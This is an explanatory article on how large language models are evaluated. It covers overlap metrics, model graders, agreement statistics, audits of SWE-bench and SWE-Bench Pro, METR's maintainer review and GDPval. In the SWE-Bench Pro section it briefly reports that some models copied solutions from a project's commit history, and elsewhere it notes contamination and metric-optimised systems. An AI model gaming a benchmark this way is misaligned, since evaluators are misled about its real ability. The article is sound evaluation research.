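# Evaluating large language models with automated scores and expert judgement

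## Automated scoring, expert grading and how they are combined

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Researchers evaluate one by giving it tasks and grading its answers. The grading can be done by software, at a tiny cost per answer, or by people who know the subject, who work slowly and are paid professional rates. Either way, the tasks usually come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that every model is given the same test. An evaluation is hybrid when its result depends on both automated scoring and human judgement.

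### Automated methods

The simplest automated method checks a model's answer against a standard that a person set in advance. For a quiz question, the standard is an answer key. If the model names Canberra as the capital of Australia and the key lists Canberra, the answer passes. For computer code, it is a unit test, a short program that runs the code on a known input and checks the output. A sorting function given 3, 1, 2 passes if it returns 1, 2, 3. These tests are inexpensive to run and give the same result every time, but someone has to know beforehand what counts as a correct answer.

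Text-overlap metrics loosen that requirement a little. A person writes one good answer, the reference, and a program counts how many words and phrases the model's answer shares with it. If the reference is "The meeting starts at noon", then "The meeting begins at noon" shares four of its five words. "We begin at twelve" means much the same but shares only the word "at".

A model grader, also called an LLM judge or an autorater, is a language model that scores another model's answers. Someone might give it a cover letter that another model wrote and ask for a mark out of ten. Its instructions usually contain criteria, and *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) lists the common ones: correctness, relevance, coherence and whether the answer follows the user's instructions. A model grader can work without a reference answer, so its use has spread to tasks that answer keys and overlap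 metrics cannot handle.

### Expert grading

An expert grader has professional knowledge of the field. The most familiar form of expert grading is rating, as when a teacher gives an essay 72 out of 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a careful version, used in the yearly contest between translation systems run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). For most languages, the graders marked every error in a passage as minor or major before giving the passage a score from 0 to 100, so the score relied less on gut feeling.

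In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees two answers to the same task and picks the better one. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, experts compare AI and human work this way. Many people find choosing easier than scoring each answer, but the choice doesn't show whether either answer is good. The summary figure is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins, and it depends on how ties are counted. A model with 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses has a win rate of 50% if ties are included in the total and 62.5% if they are excluded.

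A rubric is a list of criteria, each assigned points. A driving examiner, for example, uses one to check whether the candidate looked in the mirror, signalled and stopped at the line. Writing a rubric takes longer than giving a rating, but a rubric shows where an answer lost points, and someone other than its author can apply it.

### From BLEU to model graders

Researchers at IBM devised BLEU, the best-known overlap metric, in 2001 for machine translation. BLEU looks at runs of one, two, three and four consecutive words in the candidate translation and computes, for each length n, the share P<sub>n</sub> that also occurs in the reference. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, times a penalty b for translations that are too short:

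BLEU = b × (P<sub>1</sub> × P<sub>2</sub> × P<sub>3</sub> × P<sub>4</sub>)<sup>1/4</sup>

For "The meeting begins at noon", the shares are 4/5, 2/4, 0/3 and 0/2, so a good sentence scores zero. In practice, researchers compute BLEU over a whole test set, and they smooth the zeros when they score single sentences. Used this way, BLEU followed human judgements of translation well enough to become the field's standard metric.

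Overlap metrics suit translation better than conversation, because the source text fixes most of what a good translation can contain, while good replies in a conversation can differ widely. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, give the example of two people planning their evening, one of whom suggests a film. The reference reply turns the film down and proposes something active. A model's reply accepts with enthusiasm and mentions a new film about Turing, which is sensible but gets a BLEU score of 0. The same team measured how well overlap metrics correlated with human ratings, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation. On Twitter conversations, the best BLEU variant reached about 0.36. On technical-support chats, the team could not distinguish any metric's correlation from zero. Ratings from two halves of the human panel correlated at about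 0.95, so disagreement among the raters does not explain the weak results. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) reported a correlation of −0.883 between BLEU and human evaluation, meaning that higher human ratings went with lower BLEU scores.

Model graders came into general use in 2023. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 two-turn questions, collected answers from six models, and had both GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, pick the better answer in each pair. GPT-4 matched the human choice 85% of the time, and the humans matched each other 81% of the time. These widely cited figures exclude ties. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and a changed verdict counted as a tie. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time, and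 humans agreed with each other 63% of the time. The 85% figure therefore covers roughly the two thirds of votes in which both GPT-4 and the human had a clear preference. Agreement also rose with the difference in performance between the two models, from 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones.

The experiment also revealed weaknesses in GPT-4's grading. On ten maths questions, each tested with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When it first solved the problem itself and was then given that solution as a reference, the number fell to 3 of 20.

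The 2023 version of GPT-4 is now obsolete as a grader, and the 80% figure describes general chat, not law or medicine. Model graders have since improved. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper on a new family of translation models, compared its rubric-based model grader with ten human annotators on 651 translations between Chinese and English, and the model grader ranked above seven of the annotators.

### Capability and helpfulness

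Capability is whether a model can do the task, and helpfulness is whether the answer serves the person who asked. Zheng and colleagues found that the two can differ more than one might expect. LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as an assistant, scored 47.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, but only 2.61 out of 10 on their chat questions. Vicuna-7B, a smaller related model that the team had trained further on about 3,000 selected conversations, scored only 37.3% on MMLU but 5.95 on the chat questions.

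One of their examples shows why an answer key doesn't capture this. The user first asks a multiple-choice question about what happens to the money supply if the US central bank buys bonds, then asks for three examples of how that affects daily life. LLaMA-13B repeats three times, with small variations, that the money supply increases. Vicuna-13B explains the effects on interest rates, prices and jobs. An answer key works for the opening question but not for the follow-up, because many different replies would be good, and the best one depends on whether the user is, for example, a schoolchild or a bond trader.

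Helpfulness also has several components, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their single chat score mixes accuracy, relevance and creativity. GPT-4 assigned that score, and they write that a small set of conversations quickly teaches a model the style GPT-4 prefers, so some of Vicuna's gain may have been style. A model grader can easily score helpfulness, but checking whether the score is right requires asking people.

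### Measuring agreement

Checking a model grader means comparing its verdicts with those of experts on the same answers. Suppose both grade 100 answers as pass or fail:

| | Expert passes | Expert fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model grader passes | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| Model grader fails | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the two graders give the same verdict, here 70 + 10 out of 100, or 80%. Because both graders pass most answers, they would often agree by chance. If each gave verdicts at random while keeping its own pass rate, both would pass 0.85 × 0.75 = 63.75% of the answers and both would fail 0.15 × 0.25 = 3.75%, so chance agreement is 67.5%.

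Cohen's kappa measures how much of the room above chance the graders actually fill:

kappa = (80 − 67.5) / (100 − 67.5) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so agreement on the same 100 answers looks much weaker when reported as a kappa of 0.38.

Macro F1 handles the imbalance differently, by giving "pass" and "fail" (or, for a rubric, "met" and "not met") equal weight however often each occurs. The F1 for each verdict is the harmonic mean of two shares, the share of the model grader's verdicts that the expert confirms and the share of the expert's verdicts that the model grader matches. For passes, the shares are 70/85 and 70/75, which gives an F1 of 0.875. For fails, they are 10/15 and 10/25, which gives 0.5. Macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, about 0.69. The low F1 for fails is the useful figure because it reflects that the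 model grader caught only 10 of the 25 answers the expert rejected.

A program that passes everything would agree with this expert 75% of the time, only five points less than the model grader, but its kappa would be 0 and its macro F1 about 0.43.

None of these measures shows which grader is right. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, point out that model graders can agree with each other and still be inaccurate if they share a bias, such as the known one towards longer answers. They propose keeping a model grader if its agreement with experts is indistinguishable from the agreement between one expert and another. That seems the right standard, but agreement between experts varies widely between languages. In the 2025 WMT contest, the correlation between annotators' scores on shared passages was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic and 0.23 for Chinese.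 The Chinese team consisted of professional translators and linguists, so low agreement there does not simply mean poor graders. A model grader that correlated with experts at 0.5 would fall far below the standard in Egyptian Arabic and well above it in Chinese.

### Ways of combining the two

Experts can audit automated scores after software has graded everything, as WMT did on a large scale in 2025. Its automatic ranking averaged five scores for most languages, and the system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all but one language pair. Professional graders placed it considerably lower and ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro best overall. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, had warned that some entrants had optimised their systems for the metrics used in the ranking, which inflates scores without improving translations. The five metrics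 also did not agree especially well with one another. In about 24% of the cases the organisers compared, two metrics placed the same translation at least six tenths of the field apart.

An audit covers only the answers that experts see. In 2025 the automatic ranking also determined which systems, typically 18 per language pair, were graded by humans, so a system that the metrics undervalued might never have reached human graders. WMT (2026) announced plans for human graders to evaluate every system except broken outliers in the next round, with no preliminary automatic ranking.

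Another approach is to train a model to imitate expert graders. Researchers collect translations that humans have scored and train a network to predict the scores from the text. Three of the five metrics in WMT's 2025 ranking were trained this way. Such a network costs almost nothing to run, but its scores are only as good as the human grades it was trained on. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the organisers used plain text overlap instead, because nobody had established that the trained metrics were reliable for those languages.

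Experts can also set the criteria and leave a model to apply them. ByteDance's *Xpertbench* (2026) contains 1,346 tasks from finance, law, medicine and other professions, most with 15 to 40 criteria. A language model drafts the criteria and experts revise them. Each criterion must be plainly true or false of an answer, and each carries a weight from 1 to 10, so that missing a vital point lowers the score more than missing a minor one. The grading model also receives a few expert-graded examples that show how strictly to apply the criteria. OpenAI's HealthBench divides the work in a similar way for medical conversations. Experts contribute their judgement once, when the rubric is written, and the same rubric is used for every model tested afterwards. The score will not reflect strengths or weaknesses in an answer that the rubric's author did not foresee.

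Finally, experts can grade a small random sample of answers and use it to correct the automated average. Suppose a model grader gives 1,000 answers an average of 80 points. Experts grade 50 of them and average 75, while the model grader's average for the same 50 is 81. The model grader's scores were 6 points too high, so the corrected average for all 1,000 is 74. Statisticians call the general method prediction-powered inference. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) apply it to comparisons between translation systems, and observe that most evaluations still treat human and automated scores separately even when they report both. The correction removes the model grader's average error even if its cause is unknown, but the 50 answers must be chosen at random. If experts grade only the answers that look suspicious, they measure the model grader's error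 only on those answers, and the corrected average can be less accurate than the original.

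## Experts re-check code that passed automated tests

Unit tests can misjudge code, even though running an answer and checking what it does seems the safest form of automated scoring. A test suite gives a false pass when it accepts code that an expert would reject, and a false failure when it rejects code that works. Researchers have measured both errors on SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from real software projects, by asking experienced programmers to re-check the code or the tests.

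### How SWE-bench scores a code change

Open-source projects keep their code in a public repository. Users report bugs in issues, programmers propose fixes in pull requests, and maintainers decide whether to merge each fix into the main code. SWE-bench (2023) draws its tasks from this history. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, each task pairs a resolved issue from one of 12 Python projects with the pull request that resolved it. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a change without seeing the tests. Software then runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The other set passed before the fix and should still pass, which checks that the change didn't break anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

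Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were faulty, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per task, and kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* presented this subset in August 2024 as "verified to be non-problematic". It became the standard coding benchmark in announcements of new models.

Automated tests run code without anyone reading it, so a change can pass them and fix a bug but still duplicate code that exists elsewhere in the project, ignore its naming conventions or leave its documentation out of date. It can also mishandle an input that no test covers. Maintainers send pull requests back for all of these reasons. Some of their requirements can be turned into tests, but only if someone anticipates them. *SWE-Gate* (2026) is a benchmark with separate tests for requirements that reviewers had raised, such as compatibility. Many changes that passed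 the functional tests broke those requirements.

### METR's studies of mergeable code

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, first compared tests with human review on a small scale. In its *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human author's tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR staff then reviewed 15 of the model's changes and judged that none could be merged as it stood. The four that had passed the tests all lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of them had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and one did not implement the core function correctly. The staff estimated that fixing these four would take 26 minutes on average, while the tasks had taken the original programmers 1.3 hours on average. Four changes are far too few to estimate how often code that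 passes tests is unfit to merge, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026) improved on both points. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one on pytest, a testing tool. The changes covered 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers worked in GitHub, where they normally review code, and either accepted each change or requested revisions and gave a reason. Nobody told them whether a human or a model had written each change, though they could sometimes have guessed from the style. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the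 models, since all four test-passing changes in the 2025 study had this fault.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had in fact merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. The study therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by that baseline:

adjusted acceptance = share of AI changes accepted / share of merged human changes accepted

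A model whose changes the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted acceptance rate of 34 / 68 = 50%. Test scores need no adjustment because all the human fixes pass the tests. If a model passes the tests on 60% of issues and the maintainers would accept its change on 24%, its adjusted acceptance rate is 24 / 68, or about 35%. The gap between its test score and its acceptance rate then shrinks from 36 percentage points to 25.

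The real figures are similar to this example. Across the five models, acceptance averaged 34.9 points below the test score before adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards, with a standard error of 2.7. METR concludes that roughly half of the changes that passed the tests were unfit to merge, even after allowing for inconsistent reviewers.

The adjustment changes the scores substantially, but its baseline comes from only 47 human fixes. Sampling error alone would allow a true baseline anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR leaves this uncertainty out of its error margins. Even a baseline of 55%, however, would raise the score of the model in the example only to 44%, well below its test score of 60%. The gap also remained under a looser standard, which counted a change as good if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human fixes met this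 standard, but the models still scored roughly half their test scores.

Maintainers gave three main reasons for refusing a change: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to fix the issue at all. The tests were never meant to catch poor quality. Failure to fix the issue is more serious because the tests are meant to catch it, and it accounted for a meaningful part of the refusals. The reasons for refusal varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults in the changes that passed. Claude Opus 4 had many more changes whose only fault was quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

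### Whether the gap is widening

The study also found that maintainer acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. If that held up, tests would overstate progress as well as the level of performance. The result is much weaker than the gap itself, and it changes with the models or projects included:

| Changes included | Average gap (points) | How much more slowly acceptance rose (points a year) | Standard error of the slowdown |
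| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 24.2 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Only models that led the field at release | 20.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx | 23.3 | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest | 43.1 | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The minus sign means that on scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores. GPT-5 was not the top model by this measure when it was released, and without it the slowdown is indistinguishable from zero. The gap appears in every row, though its size varies. Pytest and Sphinx had one reviewer each, so the larger gap on pytest could be due to stricter project standards or a stricter reviewer.

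*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on Entropic Thoughts, went further than METR. It fitted lines to the five acceptance rates and tested which best predicted a model left out of the fit. A flat line had a lower error than a rising one (0.0100 against 0.0129), and the post concluded that models had not improved at programming for over a year. That conclusion is too strong, because with only five noisy points a flat line can easily have the lower error even if there is a real rise. Commenters discussing the post on LessWrong pointed out that the sample mixes flagship models with cheaper ones and stops before Claude Opus 4.5, which they regarded as a clear step up. The reasons for rejection also show progress that the acceptance rate doesn't capture, since a change that needs tidying is closer to useful than one that doesn't work.

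METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a pull request after comments. Better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems. The issues were old, and the maintainers worked without the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025.

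Co-author Joel Becker expects such gaps to close quickly. He reasons that capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap does not last, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was roughly sevenfold. The length of task it completes half the time was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. Becker's argument holds only if maintainer acceptance rises as fast as general capability, and the trend data above are not enough to tell whether it does.

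### Tests that reject working code

METR assumed that maintainers would refuse any change that failed the tests. To check this, its maintainers reviewed 31 failing changes covering 27 issues and found valid work on only one of those issues. OpenAI's audit of the tests themselves, published two weeks earlier, had found far more problems. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team re-checked every problem they raised. The audit found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these tasks.

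In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require details that are not in the task description. One task is to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, read type hints when it draws diagrams. The human fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. A model that solves the problem but gives its function a different name fails at the import, before the tests check what its code does. In another 18.8%, the tests check for work that the description leaves out. For example, a pull request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three bugs in one function. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three. Another 5.1% of tasks had other faults.

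The results of the METR and OpenAI audits can both be right because the audits addressed different questions. OpenAI checked whether a test could reject a correct fix, while METR checked whether a maintainer would merge a particular change that had failed. A change can fail an unfair test and also be bad. In addition, METR's 31 changes were not a random sample.

The 59.4% rate of faulty tests applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, not to all 500. It still amounts to 82 tasks, about 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%. The leading score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the room left for improvement was in tasks with faulty tests.

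Some models still passed those tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, needs a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. This is contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in a model's training data. To check its extent, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three reproduced human fixes or exact details of the task text for some tasks, and Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number.

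The audit doesn't estimate how many points the models gained from contamination, but contamination and strict tests make each other worse. If a test requires a name that the description leaves out, having memorized the original fix is one of the few ways to pass. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

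Scale AI designed *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) to have harder and more varied tasks, with code that models had not been trained on. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, five months after recommending it, OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a search for broken tasks in a coding benchmark. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Language-model agents that could run the tests and inspect the project's files then examined each flagged task several times. A researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision, marking 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and marked 249 as broken (34.1%).

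The audit sorts the flaws into four kinds. Overly strict tests enforce details that the task never specified, as in the pylint example. Underspecified prompts omit requirements that the tests check and a programmer could not reasonably work out. Misleading prompts point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specify one space while the hidden test requires two. These three flaws produce false failures. Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass.

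When the agents had assigned a kind of flaw, the engineers' labels overlapped with it in 74% of cases. The two reviews were not fully independent, because the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming a first opinion. The engineers and agents disagreed most about low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. The agents were probably better at spotting unfair failures than undeserved passes because only a failed attempt leaves an error to investigate.

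Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so the true share of broken tasks may be higher. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The top score of 80.3% should have raised suspicion, because if only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the model must have passed some of the broken ones. Weak tests, lucky guesses or copying could each explain part of this. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had dropped the benchmark in June because some models copied the solution from the project's commit history.

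OpenAI had a stake in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro. On Artificial Analysis's index, OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 points on that benchmark, against 64 to 84 on the other tests. The agent's overall score rose from 65 to 76 when the benchmark was replaced. But other reviews of the same 731 tasks also found many faults. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a corrected version based on publicly reported problems. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) is a more thorough revision that discards 89 tasks and repairs 391.

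| Review of the 731 public tasks | What it counted | Tasks | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Bench Pro Verified | Problems reported publicly | 119 | 16% |
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | Tasks judged broken | 200 | 27% |
| OpenAI, five engineers per task | Tasks judged broken | 249 | 34% |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Tasks repaired or removed | 480 | 66% |

The counts differ so much partly because the reviewers looked for different things. A defect can be worth repairing without being serious enough to change a verdict. Ganhotra (2026) complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its finding without the labels for individual tasks. Without them, outsiders cannot see which tasks the reviews agree on, check the judgements, or recalculate old scores using only the sound tasks.

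### Stronger tests and stricter standards

More tests can catch false passes. SWE-ABS, which *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* also describes, adds tests for code that the original tests never reach. It then generates plausible but wrong changes and writes tests to catch them. Among the 30 leading entries on SWE-bench Verified, about 20% of the changes that had passed the original tests failed the stronger ones, and all 30 entries changed rank.

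Adding tests catches more bad code, but some of the new rejections are mistakes. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), researchers checked 90 changes to Django. Of these, 60 had passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones, and 30 had passed both sets. With help from language-model agents, the researchers judged that eight of the 60 were correct. In seven of those cases, the failing test checked a detail that the issue does not specify, such as the name of a helper function or the wording of a message. In the other, the test itself was broken. The researchers also found faults in three of the 30.

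FrontierCode is designed to reduce both errors, and it is the closest thing to a follow-up of METR's study with 2026 models. More than 20 maintainers built its 150 tasks from their own projects and set the conditions a change must meet before they would merge it (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A change that misses any essential condition scores zero. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at launch, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

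One task asks for a new function that prints all warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. A maintainer would object because, if someone later changed where the function prints, the first line could be separated from the rest.

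Unlike METR's study, FrontierCode does not have maintainers read the submissions. Maintainers set the conditions in advance, and software and a model grader apply them. The tasks are also deliberately difficult, so a low score cannot be compared with METR's acceptance rates. Cognition, the company behind the benchmark, also makes a coding agent. Its announcement claims an 81% improvement over other benchmarks but describes it in two ways, as fewer false passes than SWE-Bench Pro and as fewer grading errors of any kind.

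### Whether the error is the same elsewhere

Overly strict tests also appear outside the benchmarks that OpenAI audited. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports an audit of SWE-Gym, a similar collection of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol examined 2,265 tasks. To call a task's tests too strict, they had to write an alternative fix and run the tests to show that they rejected it. They judged the tests too strict for 1,091 tasks (48%). Both models upheld that verdict for 963 of these, and only one did for the other 128. Running the tests proves that they reject the alternative fix, but deciding whether that fix is correct still requires judgement.

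OpenAI convincingly explains why the same fault keeps appearing. Programmers write the tests in a pull request to check their own change, and have no reason to allow for every other solution. Any benchmark that borrows such tests is likely to have some false failures, but their frequency has to be measured for each benchmark. The 48% for SWE-Gym and the 34% for SWE-Bench Pro come from different methods as well as different tasks, so the difference between them is hard to interpret.

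The rate of false passes is also hard to apply to other models or benchmarks. The gap METR found between automated scores and expert judgement ranged from 18 points on scikit-learn to 43 on pytest, and GPT-5 lost more to poor code quality than the Anthropic models did. Subtracting 24 points from each new model's score on another benchmark would therefore be a guess, and it would leave the models' ranking unchanged even if their code differed greatly in quality.

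## Experts compare AI and human work without knowing which is which

Most professional work has no equivalent of a unit test, and two good versions of a legal memo or slide deck may have little in common. Evaluators can instead show someone in the same job an AI's version and a professional's, both unlabeled, and ask which is better. OpenAI's GDPval uses this method for 44 occupations. The Remote Labor Index, a test built on paid freelance projects, also compares AI work with a professional's, but its evaluators judge whether a client would accept the AI's work.

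### How GDPval chooses its tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, the researchers chose the occupations that earn the most in total wages, provided that at least 60% of the work is digital. The 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers, film editors and concierges, and together earn about $3 trillion a year.

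Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the deliverable a professional produced in response. In one example from the team's 2026 conference poster, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn a document of instructions and a set of screenshots into a branded PDF that teaches colleagues how to handle reservations. An average of five people reviewed each task before it entered the benchmark.

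The paper gives the average task length as 7 hours of expert work in one place and 8.6 hours in another. Half of the tasks take 4 hours or less, but a few very long ones raise the average. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and the results below come from this subset.

### From nine comparisons to a win rate

The graders are professionals from the relevant occupation. A grader reads the request and the reference files, opens two or more unlabelled deliverables, ranks them and writes down the reasons. Each comparison takes over an hour on average, and 109 minutes the first time a grader sees a task.

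Each model attempts each task three times, and three different graders judge each attempt, which makes nine comparisons with the professional's work. Suppose the model wins three of the nine, ties one and loses five. Its score on that task is 4/9, or 44%, if ties count as successes, and 3/9, or 33%, if only wins count. The model's win rate is its average score over all 220 tasks. Grading a single model therefore requires 1,980 comparisons, which take about 2,000 hours of professional time.

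The repeated attempts average out luck in the model's output, and the repeated grading averages out personal taste. Neither does much to reduce luck in the choice of tasks, because a model that happens to suit a task will tend to do well in all nine comparisons. A score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points if all 1,980 verdicts were independent, and about 7 points if the nine verdicts on each task always matched. The true margin is somewhere in between, so a lead of 2 or 3 points may be luck.

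GDPval's headline figure counts ties as successes, so a score of 50% is slightly below parity. Two equally good professionals who tied in 10% of their comparisons would each score 55%.

### Results against professionals

The best model at launch in 2025 was Claude Opus 4.1, with 47.6% wins or ties. The latest figures that clearly come from expert graders are on the 2026 poster, where the top model reaches about 74% and several others pass 50%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) lists win-or-tie rates from April of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but does not state who graded the work.

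Scores in the original study varied widely with the format of the work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 45% to 48% on PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations but only 14% on plain text, where GPT-5 reached 22%. Different occupations produce different kinds of file, and plain-text tasks may be harder for reasons unrelated to format, so these scores don't show that models write badly and format well.

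A win rate does not show how bad the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review tasks that GPT-5 had lost. In about 29% of these ratings, the expert called the model's work bad or catastrophic. About 3% of all the ratings were catastrophic, for failures such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. In another 23%, the new expert preferred the model's version, unlike the original grader. The rest, nearly half, were acceptable but weaker than the professional's work. Someone choosing a model for a hospital would care far more about the 3% than about the overall win rate.

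The team also used win rates to estimate how much time a model could save. In the simplest scenario, a professional lets the model try once, reviews the result, and does the task from scratch if the result is not good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × professional's own time

On the public tasks, a professional needs 404 minutes on average, and reviewing the model's output takes 109. GPT-5 finishes about 90 times faster than the professional, but with a win rate of 39.0%, the whole procedure is only 1.12 times faster than working alone. With GPT-4o, whose win rate was 12.5%, the procedure is slower than working alone. The estimate ignores the consequences of serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

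### What removing the labels cannot hide

Graders who know that AI produced a piece of work may judge it more harshly, or trust its arithmetic and check it less. GDPval removed model names from the filenames but left the content and style alone, since editing them would have changed the work being tested. The work therefore still contained clues to which model produced it. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

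Formatting faults could also have revealed which files came from a model. Over half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained black squares in place of some characters, and a grader who had seen a few of these could probably recognise the next one. Noticing which of two files came from a machine is enough to bias a grader, even one who can't identify the exact model. This bias could raise or lower the models' scores. Researchers could measure it by having graders guess the origin of each file, then comparing the verdicts of those who guessed right with those of graders who guessed wrong.

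The models in GDPval also ran under different conditions, which blind grading doesn't correct. The team ran Claude, Gemini and Grok through their makers' own apps, partly because the apps handled files better, and ran OpenAI's models with web search and a tool for executing code. Even small changes to the setup can affect the results. When the team told GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting, the black squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 points. GDPval therefore measures a model together with its instructions and tools.

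### A model trained to grade like the experts

Because expert grading is slow, OpenAI also built an automated grader for the public tasks, based on GPT-5. According to a revised version of the paper by Patwardhan and colleagues, the grader receives the request, the reference files, two deliverables and an expert-written rubric, and picks the better deliverable.

To measure agreement, they give each verdict a number: 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the professional's is better, and 0.5 for a tie. For an expert's verdict H and the automated grader's verdict A,

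agreement = 1 − |H − A|

Agreement between two verdicts is scored 1 if they are identical, 0.5 if only one is a tie, and 0 if they are opposite. The automated grader's average agreement with experts was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% among the experts themselves.

A program that declared every comparison a tie would score at least 50%, so the five-point gap between the experts and the automated grader is larger than it looks. The experts score 20.8 points above 50% and the grader 15.7, about three quarters as much.

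An average also conceals the direction of the errors, which matters most when two models are close. Suppose experts compare two models with professionals 100 times each, with no ties, and the automated grader disagrees with the experts on 34 verdicts for each model:

| | Wins according to experts | Wins it turns into losses | Losses it turns into wins | Wins according to the automated grader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
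| Model A | 52 | 20 | 14 | 46 |
| Model B | 48 | 14 | 20 | 54 |

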